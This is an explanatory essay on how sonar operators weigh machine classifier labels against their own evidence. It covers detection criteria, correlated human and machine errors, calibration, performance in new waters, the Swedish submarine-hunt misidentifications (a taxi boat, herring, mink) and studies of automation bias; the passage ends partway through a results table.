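In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the *contingent criterion model* of computer-assisted detection, which holds that an operator working with an alarm should use a lower criterion for objects the machine has flagged than for those it has passed over. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed similar systems in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one.

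The cost rule gives the size of each criterion. With a miss 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the operator should say "mine" whenever the odds are better than 1 to 50. The classifier's output sets the odds before the operator looks, so the operator's own evidence has to make up the difference:

| What the operator knows | Odds before looking | Likelihood ratio the operator's own evidence must exceed |
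|---|---|---|
| No classifier in use | 1 to 99 | 2 |
| Classifier flagged the object | 1 to 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Classifier did not flag it | 1 to 940 | 19 |

Without a classifier, the operator needs to see something twice as common on mines as on harmless objects to treat a contact as a mine. If the classifier flags the contact, the operator should keep it unless what they see is at least nine times as common on harmless objects. An indistinct shadow would not be enough to reject it, but a clear view of a lobster pot would. If the classifier doesn't flag the contact, the operator needs strong evidence to treat it as a mine, such as a visible row of sensor horns.

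If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the operator in the example was using a criterion of about 1.3 on flagged contacts, which would be right if a miss were only four times as bad as a false alarm. With the same eyesight and training but a criterion of 0.11, the operator would keep 98% of the true flags and 42% of the false ones. The total cost would fall to 157 units, lower than for either acting on every flag or reviewing them strictly. Predictive value would be only 30%, half that of the strict review, so a commander who judged operators by the share of their reported mines that turned out to be real would reward the strict review despite its higher total cost.

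Meyer and Kuchar point out that the ratio between the operator's two criteria depends only on how well the classifier separates mines from clutter. In this example, the criterion when the classifier doesn't flag an object is 171 times the criterion when it does. A higher base rate or a more serious miss lowers both criteria by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio would be 1 for a useless classifier, because its flags would carry no information, while a perfect classifier would make the operator's own evidence irrelevant. In practice, operators tend to move their criterion less than a useful alarm warrants.

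The best threshold for the classifier depends on how the operator reviews its output, and the best way to review depends on the threshold, so whoever sets the threshold should know how the operator will work. With a lower threshold, the classifier might flag the two missed mines, and a skilled operator could discard many of the extra false flags. Lowering it would be a poor choice if nobody had time to check the extra flags.

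### What two judgements can achieve together

So far the operator has worked with a yes-or-no flag. A machine that passes on a graded score gives the operator more to work with, and there is a simple formula for the best the two can do together. If *d′₁* and *d′₂* are their separate sensitivities and their errors are independent, the ideal combination has a sensitivity of

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

If the operator's d′ is 1.5 and the classifier's is 2.0 on a harder sonar task, the team's d′ is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. On a test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets and a neutral criterion, the operator alone would be right 77% of the time, the classifier 84% and the team 89%.

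The formula comes from adding the two sets of evidence after weighting each by its sensitivity. The average gap between targets and non-targets becomes 1.5 × 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 6.25. The random errors also add up, but they partly cancel because they are independent, so their combined spread is only 2.5. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives the team's d′ of 2.5. If the operator gave both sources equal weight, d′ would fall only slightly, to 2.47, according to a formula in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016). Such figures assume that errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large for targets and non-targets. According to the tutorial, these assumptions are rarely strictly correct.

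A yes-or-no label loses some of the gain because a borderline "mine" and an obvious one look the same to the operator. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible results for many pairs of sensitivities and found that subtracting 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂ under the square root fits them closely. For this pair the result is 2.3. The benefit is greatest when the operator and classifier are about equally good. An operator with a d′ of 1 working with a classifier whose d′ is 2 raises the combined d′ only to about 2.06, and could easily lower it by giving their own judgment too much weight. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) apply similar reasoning to weapon systems and calculate that a person's share in causing the outcome is often small even when they formally have a major role.

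### Why the operator and the machine make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in sonar work. When two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the ideal sensitivity becomes

d′ = √((d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r·d′₁·d′₂) / (1 − r²))

If the operator has a sensitivity of 1.5, the classifier has a sensitivity of 2.0, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the team reaches about 2.1, barely more than the classifier alone. At a correlation of 0.75, the operator adds nothing.

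One cause of matching errors is that the operator and the classifier usually look at the same sonar image. If a fish swam through the beam and left a shadow behind a stone, both see a stone with a mine's shadow. Skill cannot recover the echo that the fish blocked, so both make the same error.

The operator and the classifier can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same cues, even when their data differ. A classifier trained on contacts that analysts labelled tends to learn the cues those analysts used, along with their mistakes. If analysts have always taken a sharp rectangular shadow as the sign of a mine, both the operator and the classifier will flag a discarded refrigerator as a possible mine. A second sonar pass would provide new data, but both might misread it in the same way.

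*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system as each having a collection of cues, some of which they share. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared cues twice. Suppose a shadow of a certain length is ten times as common behind mines as behind clutter, and both the operator and the classifier judge by it. If the odds of a mine start at 1 to 99, the shadow raises them to 10 to 99, or about 9%. An operator who treats the classifier's agreement as separate evidence multiplies by ten again and gets 100 to 99, or about 50%, even though both judgements rest on the same shadow.

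In this model, making the machine more capable can lower the team's accuracy if the operator fully trusts the machine, ignores the overlap, and already has more than half of the machine's cues. This happens because the operator counts more evidence twice. Some distrust of the machine can then help by accident. An operator who allows for the overlap never does worse than either the operator or the machine would alone.

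*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four image-interpreting AI models at spotting synthetic pictures in legal evidence. Across 999 images, a person's accuracy correlated only weakly with any one model's, at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' accuracy correlated with one another's at 0.66 to 0.84. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the correlation of the underlying evidence for targets and non-targets separately. Sonar operators may also differ from people looking at photographs. Still, the figures suggest that a second AI model is a poorer check on the first than a person would be.

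Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed how the performance of an ideal group depends on its size, its members' sensitivities and the correlation between their observations. Four independent observers with a d′ of 1.5 each could reach 3.0. If their errors correlate at 0.5, four can reach only 1.9, and no number of them could exceed about 2.1. One observer with a magnetometer reading may be worth more than all the others, because magnetometer errors have little to do with sonar errors. Errors in opposite directions are better still. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that in this case a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each source is.

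### When a score is a probability

When the classifier displays "mine, 0.9", the operator can treat that as a 90% chance that the contact is a mine and apply the cost rule directly only if the classifier is *calibrated*. This means that about 90% of the contacts scored 0.9 are mines, about 70% of those scored 0.7 are mines, and so on.

Classifiers usually use a function called softmax to make their scores add up to one. The scores then look like probabilities, whether or not they match how often the classifier is right. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) states that a low calibration error justifies reading scores as probabilities, and that using softmax does not. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that looked for vehicles in images gave scores too close to zero and one. The remedy was to fit a curve that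 converts each raw score into a less extreme one. Moore and colleagues warn that the method they used to train their sonar networks, which gives less weight to easy examples, leaves scores poorly calibrated. They chose the best threshold for each network after training instead of assuming 0.5.

Testing calibration requires contacts already known to be mines or not. The tester groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were mines. Suppose 100 contacts scored about 0.9 and 60 of them were mines, while another 100 scored about 0.6 and 50 were mines. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and their average, weighted by the number of contacts in each group, is 0.2. This average is the *expected calibration error*, which *ModelNet40-E* (2025) uses to compare classifiers of three-dimensional shapes as the noise in the data increases.

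When targets are rare, an average over all objects can hide a serious fault. If the classifier in the 2,000-object example gives a score of 0.9 to each of the 117 objects it flags and zero to the rest, the scores for flagged objects are far too high, because only 15% of them are mines. But the 1,883 zeros are almost exactly right, so the expected calibration error is only about 0.045, which looks excellent. An operator who deals only with flagged objects should ask for the calibration error among those objects.

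Good calibration also does not show that a classifier is sensitive. A classifier that gave all 2,000 objects a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone find a mine.

### New waters and new targets

A classifier calibrated under one set of conditions may be miscalibrated under another, even if only the base rate changes. If a classifier is calibrated on images with seven mines to thirty pieces of clutter, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the object is a mine. Where there is one mine to 159 pieces of clutter, an object with the same score has about a 20% chance of being a mine. This error is easy to correct by rescaling the odds, provided both base rates are known and the mines and clutter look the same as before.

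Targets usually look or sound different in new waters. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on underwater communication signals, distinguishes four changes that can cause a classifier to make errors: the noise level, the way sound travels through the water, the settings of the signal itself, and the move from simulated to real data. The move from simulated to real data matters for mine detection because real examples are scarce and expensive to collect, so developers are tempted to simulate them. In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, Blanford and Williams made sonar images of plastic spheres in a laboratory and simulated the same scenes. When the images showed only the spheres, neural networks could tell real images from simulated ones almost perfectly. A classifier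 trained on such simulations might therefore learn details that no real object has.

When conditions change, confidence scores don't necessarily fall along with accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes a network trained on digits from postcodes and house numbers. Its calibration error was about 1.5% on similar data and about 16% on a different collection of handwritten digits. Digits are far easier to classify than sonar contacts, and switching between digit collections is a milder change than moving to a different ocean.

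The clearest recent evidence from sonar comes from passive listening. The best classifiers make few errors on DeepShip, a public collection of ship recordings. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) reports 99.3% accuracy at telling four types of ship apart. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) used a harder version of the same collection. It kept each recording entirely within either the training or the test data, and simulated different hydrophones, extra noise and echoes from a second sound path. An ordinary classifier was then right about 69% of the time on ship types it had been trained on. On ShipsEar, a collection of different ships recorded in different waters with different equipment, it was right 47% of the time.

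A classifier's test accuracy can overstate how well it will do elsewhere if the same vessels appear in its training and test data, as *ONCship* (2026) finds. Of the test recordings that Hu and colleagues could match to a named vessel, 74% came from a vessel that was also in the training data. Their improved system identified the ship type correctly for 88% of clips from vessels in its training data, but only 65% of clips from new ones. A classifier can score well by recognising the sound of one tanker's worn propeller, which doesn't help it identify other tankers. Before relying on a quoted accuracy, an operator should find out whether the test included ships, or stretches of seabed, that were not in the training data. Moore and colleagues tested seabed image classifiers this way, trying each network on a region left out of its training data. All the networks had learned their training images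 almost perfectly, but their average precision on the new region ranged from 0.55 to 0.90.

Classifiers have even more trouble with types of target missing from their training data. Hu and colleagues also played their classifiers recordings of a ship type left out of training, along with background noise, and counted how often the software rejected them as unknown. Using the best of three standard measures of strangeness, the ordinary classifier rejected fewer than 18% of these clips in the simulated conditions. Given one clip of a known type and one of a new type, it rated the new one as stranger only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is that the rejection threshold was fixed in advance, while changes in the sea can raise or lower all the scores together.

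Software that adapts itself to new conditions is not always reliable either. Several of the methods that Hu and colleagues tested adjust to the sounds they have just received. They were about 72% accurate when clips from many ships arrived in mixed order, but only about 42% accurate when the clips arrived as they would at sea, with one ship passing at a time. In the second case, the software adjusted to the ship instead of the water and did worse than the classifier that had not adapted. Their own system avoided this problem and reached 75% to 79% accuracy. It rejected about 60% of the unknown clips, but also between a quarter and a third of the clips from ship types it knew.

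An operator in new waters therefore needs some local evidence before treating a score as a probability. A small random sample helps. Suppose a camera inspects a random 20 of the 117 flagged contacts and three are mines. The best estimate of the predictive value is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. That interval is too wide to recalibrate a score, but it is enough to reject a claim that two flags in three are mines. It may also be enough to act on, because even at 3%, treating a flag as a mine is the better choice if a miss is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

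## Testing the label against expert knowledge and context

Operators must judge many seabed contacts before a camera can show what they are, and submarine hunters rarely have a camera to send. Looking again at the same sonar image adds little, because the operator and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes on it. An operator adds more by using evidence the classifier never received, such as the pattern of the surrounding seabed or the knowledge that a ferry passes every evening.

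### Cues that a classifier may not use

On a sonar image, the operator checks whether an object's shadow fits its echo. An object lying on the seabed casts a shadow that starts where its echo ends, so a gap between the two means the object is suspended in the water, like a fish or a moored mine. The operator also looks at the surrounding seabed. A sand ripple can cast a shadow like a mine's, but dozens of neighbouring ripples will cast similar shadows at regular intervals. Kwon and colleagues' classifier sorts small patches of an image, so it has no information about ripples outside the patch.

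Sonar resolution limits how much of an object's shape an operator can check. *Image Enhancement in Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Hansen, Groen and Callow) reports that a typical sidescan sonar resolves 20 to 30 centimetres along its track at a range of 100 metres, so a mine covers about two independent pixels in that direction. With a good synthetic aperture sonar, it covers more than 15. An operator who reports a rounded end from two pixels is probably filling in the shape from memory. A view from another side helps more than a longer look at the first, which is why *Automatic Target Classification Using Multiple Sidescan Sonar Images of Different Orientations* (Zerr, Stage and Guerrero) combines several views of each target.

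Passive sonar operators work with the tones, rhythm and character of a sound. A ship's machinery produces steady tones, which appear as lines on a display of frequency over time. Matthews, Bos and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling the Effectiveness of Tools to Assist Sonar Operators*, describe ships as having several base frequencies with related harmonics, which are multiples of the base. The operator looks for a pattern that matches a known source's signature. The propeller adds a beat that can show how fast the shaft turns and sometimes how many blades the propeller has.

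Movement over time rules out some explanations that a single image or sound clip leaves open. A contact that holds a steady course against the current is not a drifting log. An operator who knows the ferry timetable, the fishing season and the local animals can rule out other explanations. Water conditions matter too, because temperature and salinity change how sound travels, as Brändström (2000) explains in *Minkar eller ubåtar i den svenska ubåtsjakten*, a study of Sweden's submarine hunts. Echoes from the surface and the bottom can also give a false picture of what is down there.

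### A submarine or a taxi boat?

On 12 October 1982, during a hunt for foreign submarines in the Stockholm archipelago, hydrophones off the island of Mälsten picked up 3 minutes and 47 seconds of propeller noise. Swedish analysts attributed it to a submarine. In the early 1990s the authorities presented the recording in Moscow as evidence of a Soviet submarine, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's page *Tape-recordings from the Sonar System at Mälsten, Stockholm Achipelago, 12 October 1982*.

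The Swedish Armed Forces ordered a new analysis from the Swedish Defence Research Agency in 2008 and announced it in *New analysis of sounds from submarine hunt* (2008). During the analysis, the agency learned that a taxi boat, the *Amalia*, had been in the area that afternoon. Her skipper had heard the recording and thought it sounded very much like his boat. The agency then recorded the *Amalia*, which still had the same engine and propeller, and compared the sounds. The findings below come from Sangfelt and Sundin's *Resultat av Analysuppdrag HKV 23 321:61522, MTRL ref 252:3301* (2008). The last column adds a judgement of how much weight each finding carries.

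| Cue | Finding | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the sound | At times very similar to the *Amalia* at four to five knots | Taxi boat, weakly |
| Propeller rhythm | 3.23 turns a second, the same as the *Amalia* on one of her runs | Taxi boat, weakly |
| Blades | One blade makes most of the noise; the *Amalia* has a nick in one blade tip | Taxi boat |
| Engine tone | 28.3 hertz, as calculated for the *Amalia*'s engine at that propeller speed | Taxi boat, strongly |
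| Local traffic | The log and the skipper place the *Amalia* nearby that afternoon | Taxi boat |
| Uneven sidebands, faint tones on either side of the main ones | Known from underwater sources, never clearly shown from a surface vessel | Submarine |
| Loudness rising and falling every six seconds | Matches the period of the Baltic swell | Neither |
| Tones at 3.06 hertz and its multiples | Present throughout the hour-long tape | Neither: the tape recorder probably made them |

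The rhythm is weak evidence because a skipper or a submarine's crew can run a propeller at almost any speed. The engine tone is much better evidence. The *Amalia*'s engine turns 2.92 times for each turn of the propeller and fires three times per engine turn, so it fires 8.76 times per propeller turn at any speed. At 3.23 propeller turns a second, that gives 28.3 hertz, and the analysts found a tone at that frequency on the old tape. The tone is not a multiple of the propeller's rate or the recorder's. Another boat with the same engine and gearbox would produce it too, and the tape has so many stray tones that the match could be a coincidence, but there is no particular reason to expect that ratio from a submarine.

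Sangfelt and Sundin list six points in favour of the taxi boat, but three of them (the similar sound, the similar rhythm pattern and the equal speed) describe the same propeller noise, so they are not independent evidence. The log is independent of the tape, but the boat's presence in the afternoon may not coincide with the recording. Nobody noted when the recording was made, and PRIO puts it anywhere between 10:30 and 16:30.

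The submarine became the accepted answer because of the sidebands. In 1993 the agency's task was to strengthen the case for a submarine. Its researchers towed a loudspeaker under water south of Mälsten, and the swell produced uneven sidebands, as theory predicted. This showed that a submarine could produce the effect. But the effect favoured a submarine only if surface vessels produced it less often, and the agency had neither a theory nor measurements for surface vessels. The researchers had also heard that the surface was clear apart from a motorboat to the north. By 2007 it was evident that nobody knew what had been on the surface that day.

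The new analysis concluded that the *Amalia* was the likely source but did not claim proof, because recordings of the vessel showed only hints of the sidebands. It did not settle what made the other sounds. A later part of the tape contains thuds and what PRIO describes as the sound of hydraulic valves. There the operator reported a "probable submarine" and, ten minutes later, a "certain submarine". PRIO reports that specialists, whom it does not name, still agree with him. An explanation for one contact should not be used to classify the next, even on the same tape.

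The night before, the operator at Mälsten had noticed the noise between 12 and 20 kilohertz rise several times and had also noted drizzle. Sangfelt and Sundin concluded that the noise was rain, partly because nearby weather stations had logged rain and the spectrum fitted light to moderate rain. The best evidence was that the noise at one hydrophone did not correlate with the noise at the others. The same sound from a single vessel would have reached all of them at slightly different times, whereas different raindrops make the noise at each one.

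The analysts could not determine the origin of a sonar ping from the same evening. Nearly all its features matched the navy's own helicopter sonar, but that sonar could not normally send a steady tone and a sweeping one together. The ping came from either a faulty friendly sonar or a foreign one, and the analysts were right to leave both possibilities open on that evidence.

### What sonar skill consists of

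The U.S. Navy paid for many laboratory studies of its sonar operators between the 1950s and the 1980s. In *Detection and Recognition Performance of Sonar Operators in a Multimodal Task*, Kobus, Russotti and colleagues (1985) had nine highly trained operators try to find five recorded targets using sound, a visual display, or both. Each target's signal started too faint to notice and rose by three decibels a minute.

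| | By ear | By eye | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect | 157 seconds | 208 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Average time to classify correctly | 190 seconds | 225 seconds | 213 seconds |

None of these average differences was statistically significant. Performance depended on the target, with one hardest to find by eye and another hardest to find by ear. Operators using both sound and display did about as well on each target as they did with the single sense that suited it better, so an operator who does not know which target to expect should use both. Using both may slow classification, however. After detecting a target, operators took 32 seconds on average to classify it by ear and 53 seconds with sound and display together.

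These times make operators look faster than they would be on an ordinary watch, because the experimenter announced the start of each trial and named a ten-degree sector, and a target was always present. Operators who know that a target is there usually find more targets than those who are keeping watch without knowing this. Mackie (1967), in *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, credits the Navy's research programme with the first systematic measurements of that gap. He also considers the most important subjective factor in detection to be an operator's personal criterion for which echoes are worth investigating. Operators usually don't report the echoes they dismiss in this first, quick screening, so nobody can later check whether they were right.

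Recognising cues and drawing the right conclusion from them are separate skills. In *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals*, Mackie (1974) reports an experiment in which experienced submarine sonarmen classified each recording four times. They were right 39% of the time after listening for ten seconds and 44% after listening for as long as they liked, up to five minutes. Accuracy rose to 49% after they had to say whether each of eight standard cues was present and count the propeller's beat, and to 57% after a computer showed them the correct cues.

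Each attempt also gave the operator more time with the same recording, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Better hearing would have helped the operators, but in the last step, with every cue correct, they still misclassified 43% of the contacts. Some targets sound alike, and Mackie attributes much of the confusion between threatening and harmless vessels to that overlap. Faulty reasoning from the cues accounts for some of the rest, since a simple decision tree improved experienced operators' results in a separate Navy study.

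Operators' vocabulary for sounds is a poor substitute for such a procedure. Sonarmen describe cargo ships as "laboring" more than they do warships. But when Mackie's team asked untrained listeners to rate recordings on about thirty descriptive words, only four distinguished the sounds consistently: hiss, high-pitched, pulsing and squeal. Experienced sonarmen did much the same. Their ratings differed somewhat between types of ship, but the types overlapped too much for the words to help classify them. "It sounds labored" is therefore a weak reason to override a label. An observation such as "the beat is 3.2 a second with no dominant blade" is better because another operator can check it.

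### People and algorithms on the same images

Comparing a person with an algorithm requires knowing how often each misses targets and how often each raises false alarms. In one test on real sidescan images, ten people tried to tell 234 man-made, mine-like objects, laid for the purpose, from 105 pieces of natural clutter. The researchers plotted the people's average hit rate against their false-alarm rate and compared an algorithm with that curve, so a reader can compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. In a more recent trial, a neural network raised more false alarms than an experienced operator. That result alone could mean that the network was worse at telling mines from clutter, or only that it had a lower threshold for labelling an object a mine.

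More than two-thirds of the objects in the test with ten people were targets, while an operator at sea may see one target among a hundred contacts. People tend to accept weaker evidence for a target when targets are common, so the false-alarm rate in such a test may not match the rate on a real survey.

Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On Human Perception and Automatic Target Recognition*, came closer to real work by using images from an actual mine search at sea, with people acting as operators. They measured how recognition changed with the amount of human effort under several ways of sharing the images. This is more useful than asking whether people or algorithms perform better, because operator time is scarce on a survey. If a team finds nearly as many mines when the operator views a tenth of the images, the operator can spend the time saved on the difficult ones.

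Lopera Tellez (2019) tested a way of dividing sonar images between an operator and a computer. In *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, she used images from real mine-countermeasures exercises on the Belgian continental shelf. She mapped how difficult the seabed made object recognition, based on how uneven its texture was, and used this to divide the images. The follow-up, *Underwater threat recognition* (2019), also took account of image resolution, in three classes (pixels of up to 5 centimetres, 5 to 10 centimetres, and larger). Both trials found that the operator should be part of the process and that software could extend what operators achieve. They support combining the two but do not show that either is better on its own.

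The software in these trials predates current deep networks, so its accuracy does not show what a network can do now. The seabed probably still matters, since the modern networks that Moore and colleagues tested also did worse on regions missing from their training data. The findings about people are also likely to hold, because they concern hearing, memory and expectation rather than the equipment. The exact times in the 1985 experiment may not hold, since they depended on a display that took 16 seconds to refresh completely.

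### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Operators often cannot say why a contact looks wrong to them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions quickly, agreed on two conditions for trusting such a hunch. The work must offer cues that reliably accompany particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is no substitute for these conditions, because people can feel just as sure when neither holds. Skill in one part of a job also does not guarantee skill in another.

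Sonar work partly meets the first condition because some of its cues are dependable. An object's height determines the length of its shadow, and a gearbox fixes the ratio of engine speed to propeller speed. Other cues are less dependable, since burial can remove a shadow and a quiet ship nearby can sound like a noisy one farther away.

The greater difficulty is that operators often do not learn whether their labels were right. In mine hunting, a diver may identify a contact days after the operator labelled it, and the operator may never hear the result. Divers do not check most of the contacts that operators reject, so operators learn about their false alarms far more often than about their misses. In submarine hunting, Mackie found that many contacts are never positively identified. An operator who assumes that a wrong classification was right will then reinforce the mistake each time they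 repeat it. Operators may also go months or years without hearing some types of target.

Recordings with known answers can provide the missing feedback. Mackie's team gave Navy trainees three hours of practice at recognising cues, with a computer correcting each answer. The trainees then judged 76% of cues correctly, about as well as experienced petty officers. But they were only about ten percentage points better than chance at naming the type of target, or nineteen points better if they had also learned a decision tree. Three hours of feedback can therefore teach trainees to recognise cues, but not to identify targets reliably from them. In another study, experienced sonarmen classified contacts better when they could play reference recordings alongside the unknown contact, and the weaker sonarmen improved most.

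An operator's hunch about a familiar type of contact on a familiar seabed deserves some weight, especially if divers or cameras have checked the operator's earlier classifications. Even twenty years of experience deserves much less weight if nobody has checked the classifications. To find out which kind of experience an operator has, a commander can ask when someone last proved one of the operator's classifications wrong.

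### The herring and the mink

In Sweden's submarine hunts, experts learned a regular cue without feedback. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base, so the threat was real. Over the following years, the navy repeatedly heard a faint crackling and squeaking, which it called the "typical sound". Radiolab's radio documentary *Red Herring* (2021) tells the story through Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, two of the scientists who investigated the sound. The navy graded reports from 1 (certainly a submarine) to 6 (impossible to tell), and it automatically gave a 1 to any contact with the typical sound.

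The recordings were secret, so no marine biologist could hear them. In 1996 the navy asked Wahlberg and Westerberg, who studied fish and underwater sound, to join a committee of outside experts. Both suspected air bubbles as soon as they heard the tape. Herring were a likely source because a duct connects their swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that keeps them afloat, to the anal opening.

The first tests used dead herring squeezed in an aquarium and a live herring in a tube attached to a vacuum pump. Neither sound matched the recording. But neither test reproduced a frightened shoal, so the results would have been weak evidence whether or not the sounds matched. Wahlberg then lowered a hydrophone into a fishing trap that held thousands of herring and heard the typical sound. The navy officially accepted the herring explanation in 1999.

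*Red Herring* relies on the two men's memories, but *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release* (2003) describes the sound itself, a "pulsed chirp" that lasts 32 to 133 milliseconds and contains 7 to 50 pulses. Its main frequency falls from about 4.1 to 3.0 kilohertz. These figures come from only 11 chirps, but no other marine animal was known to produce the sound. An operator can look for this pattern on a display, but could not look for a sound described only as "typical".

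The typical sound consistently accompanied herring rather than submarines, but the navy never received the feedback that would have shown this. When a hunt found no submarine, the boat could have escaped. Active sonar gave stronger evidence that the label was wrong. According to Wahlberg, the object making the sound sometimes split into two, then into four, and later joined up again. A shoal of fish can easily do that, but the navy had specialists try to work out how the Soviet Union could have built a submarine that did it.

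Animals other than herring were also involved. In 1992 the navy introduced more sensitive sonar buoys, which detected a rhythmic rattling that analysts called "compressed cavitation". They believed that only a propeller at least seven metres down could make it. Brändström counts six such recordings in 1992 and six in 1993, separately from those of the typical sound. All twelve received the grade "certain submarine". In each case observers had reported a clear surface, and only one buoy had picked up the sound. Analysts correctly concluded that the source must have been close to the buoy.

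Swedish and Russian experts discussed one of the recordings in January 1993. They agreed that it contained man-made sound from a noisy source, and that the source must be an underwater craft if there had been no vessels on the surface. Their agreement did little to support the label, because neither group had considered animals as a possible source.

In April and early May 1994, about thirty reports came from a single stretch of the archipelago during an exercise. It was hard to believe that so many submarines were in one place. Researchers had already begun to doubt that the source was deep, and they first suggested a swimming roe deer. On 28 July, a crew near Stockholm recorded the sound, looked towards the buoy and saw a small animal. The crew connected the sound with the animal, but the recording was still graded "certain submarine".

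The military then tested mink. In 37 trials that September, the animals swam first to any buoy in the water and then to land. About half the trials produced the sound, which the hydrophones detected from 10 to 20 metres away. This short range explained why only one buoy picked it up at a time. The navy's reference library had included deer, elk and shoals of fish, but no small mammals. Its analysts had compared each sound with everything on file and chosen the best fit, as a classifier does when the right category is missing.

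Of 42 reports linked to compressed cavitation, the military re-examined 15 and traced 14 to an animal source. It then stopped treating the sound as evidence of submarines. These results concern particular sounds and do not rule out submarines on other occasions, but they show that a wrong classification can affect diplomacy. In 1994 the Swedish prime minister, Carl Bildt, sent the Russian president a sharp letter about continuing intrusions. An inquiry for the Swedish Government (2001) concluded that the assessments a commission adopted in 1983 had also lacked the stability and grounding in reality needed for a balanced political response.

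### Telling evidence from expectation

The operator needs context, but some context only repeats what the operator already believes. The *Amalia*'s log is evidence about the propeller noise, because the boat was less likely to be nearby if a submarine had made the noise. The Soviet submarine that ran aground in 1981 justifies a higher base rate, but it is not evidence about any later sound, because it would have run aground whether that sound came from a submarine or a shoal of fish. The operator should therefore count the grounding only once, in the base rate.

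Expectation becomes harmful when it also changes what the operator hears. Mackie's team played recordings to experienced sonarmen and suggested what each contact might be. Half of the suggestions were true and half were false but plausible. The suggestions changed which cues the sonarmen reported, and those cues tended to follow stereotypes of each type of ship. Mackie had already noticed that instructors, who knew what was on their training tapes, seemed to hear cues in them that others could not.

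This can cause large errors. Suppose an intelligence warning justifies raising the odds that a contact is a submarine to 1 to 9. The operator then hears an uncertain beat, which is three times as common with submarines as with other sources. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. But if the warning also makes the uncertain beat sound like a clear propeller, the operator may treat it as thirty times as common with submarines. The odds then become 30 to 9, a probability of 77%, because the warning has been counted twice.

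Two questions separate the useful items of context from the rest. Could someone who had never seen or heard this contact establish the fact? And would the fact be more likely under one explanation than under the other? The Swedish cases give examples of each combination:

| Context | Established without the contact? | More likely under one explanation? | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a boat in the area | Yes | Yes | As evidence |
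| Rain at nearby weather stations | Yes | Yes | As evidence |
| Submarine aground the year before | Yes | No | In the base rate, once |
| "The surface was clear" | Only if somebody looked and kept a record | Yes | As evidence, after checking the record |
| Earlier contacts graded "certain" on the same sound | No | No | Not at all, until something else confirms them |

The last row describes the mistake the Swedish navy made. Many earlier detections graded as certain submarines seemed to support identifying each new recording of the typical sound as a submarine, but all those grades rested on the same untested assumption. Air-defence crews have made similar mistakes within minutes.

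An operator who has time should write down the cues before reading the label or the intelligence warning, and then note what would count against the favoured explanation. If that explanation is a submarine, for example, the contact splitting into four would count against it. If the operator has already read the warning, a colleague who has not can listen to the same recording and report what they hear. Supervisors can also repeat Mackie's experiment on their own crews, using old contacts of known identity and some false suggestions. If an operator's list of cues changes with the suggestion, the crew should rely less on that operator's cues whenever a warning is in force.

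## Accepting or rejecting the label under time pressure

An operator has eight seconds to judge a sonar contact and thinks it is a rock, but the classifier has labelled it "mine-like". With no time for another sonar pass, the operator must either keep the first judgement or accept the label. Either choice can be a mistake. *Automation bias* is following a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

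A single bad outcome does not show that the operator made a bad decision. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and the operator 70%, accepting the classifier's answer is usually sensible, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Experiments can distinguish poor decisions from bad luck because the researchers know the right answers and control how often the machine errs. In an early experiment, Mosier and colleagues (1992) put pilots in a simulator with an engine fire. Some used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Three-quarters of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. More recent experiments with military personnel have found much less automation bias, though some of their numbers are easy to misread.

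### Cadets, civilians and unknown aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked people to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Each person practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then judged ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a fictional adviser gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

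The participants were 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and no older than 25. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the AI's advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could check every feature themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice on the easier aircraft | 516 | 1,592 |
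| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
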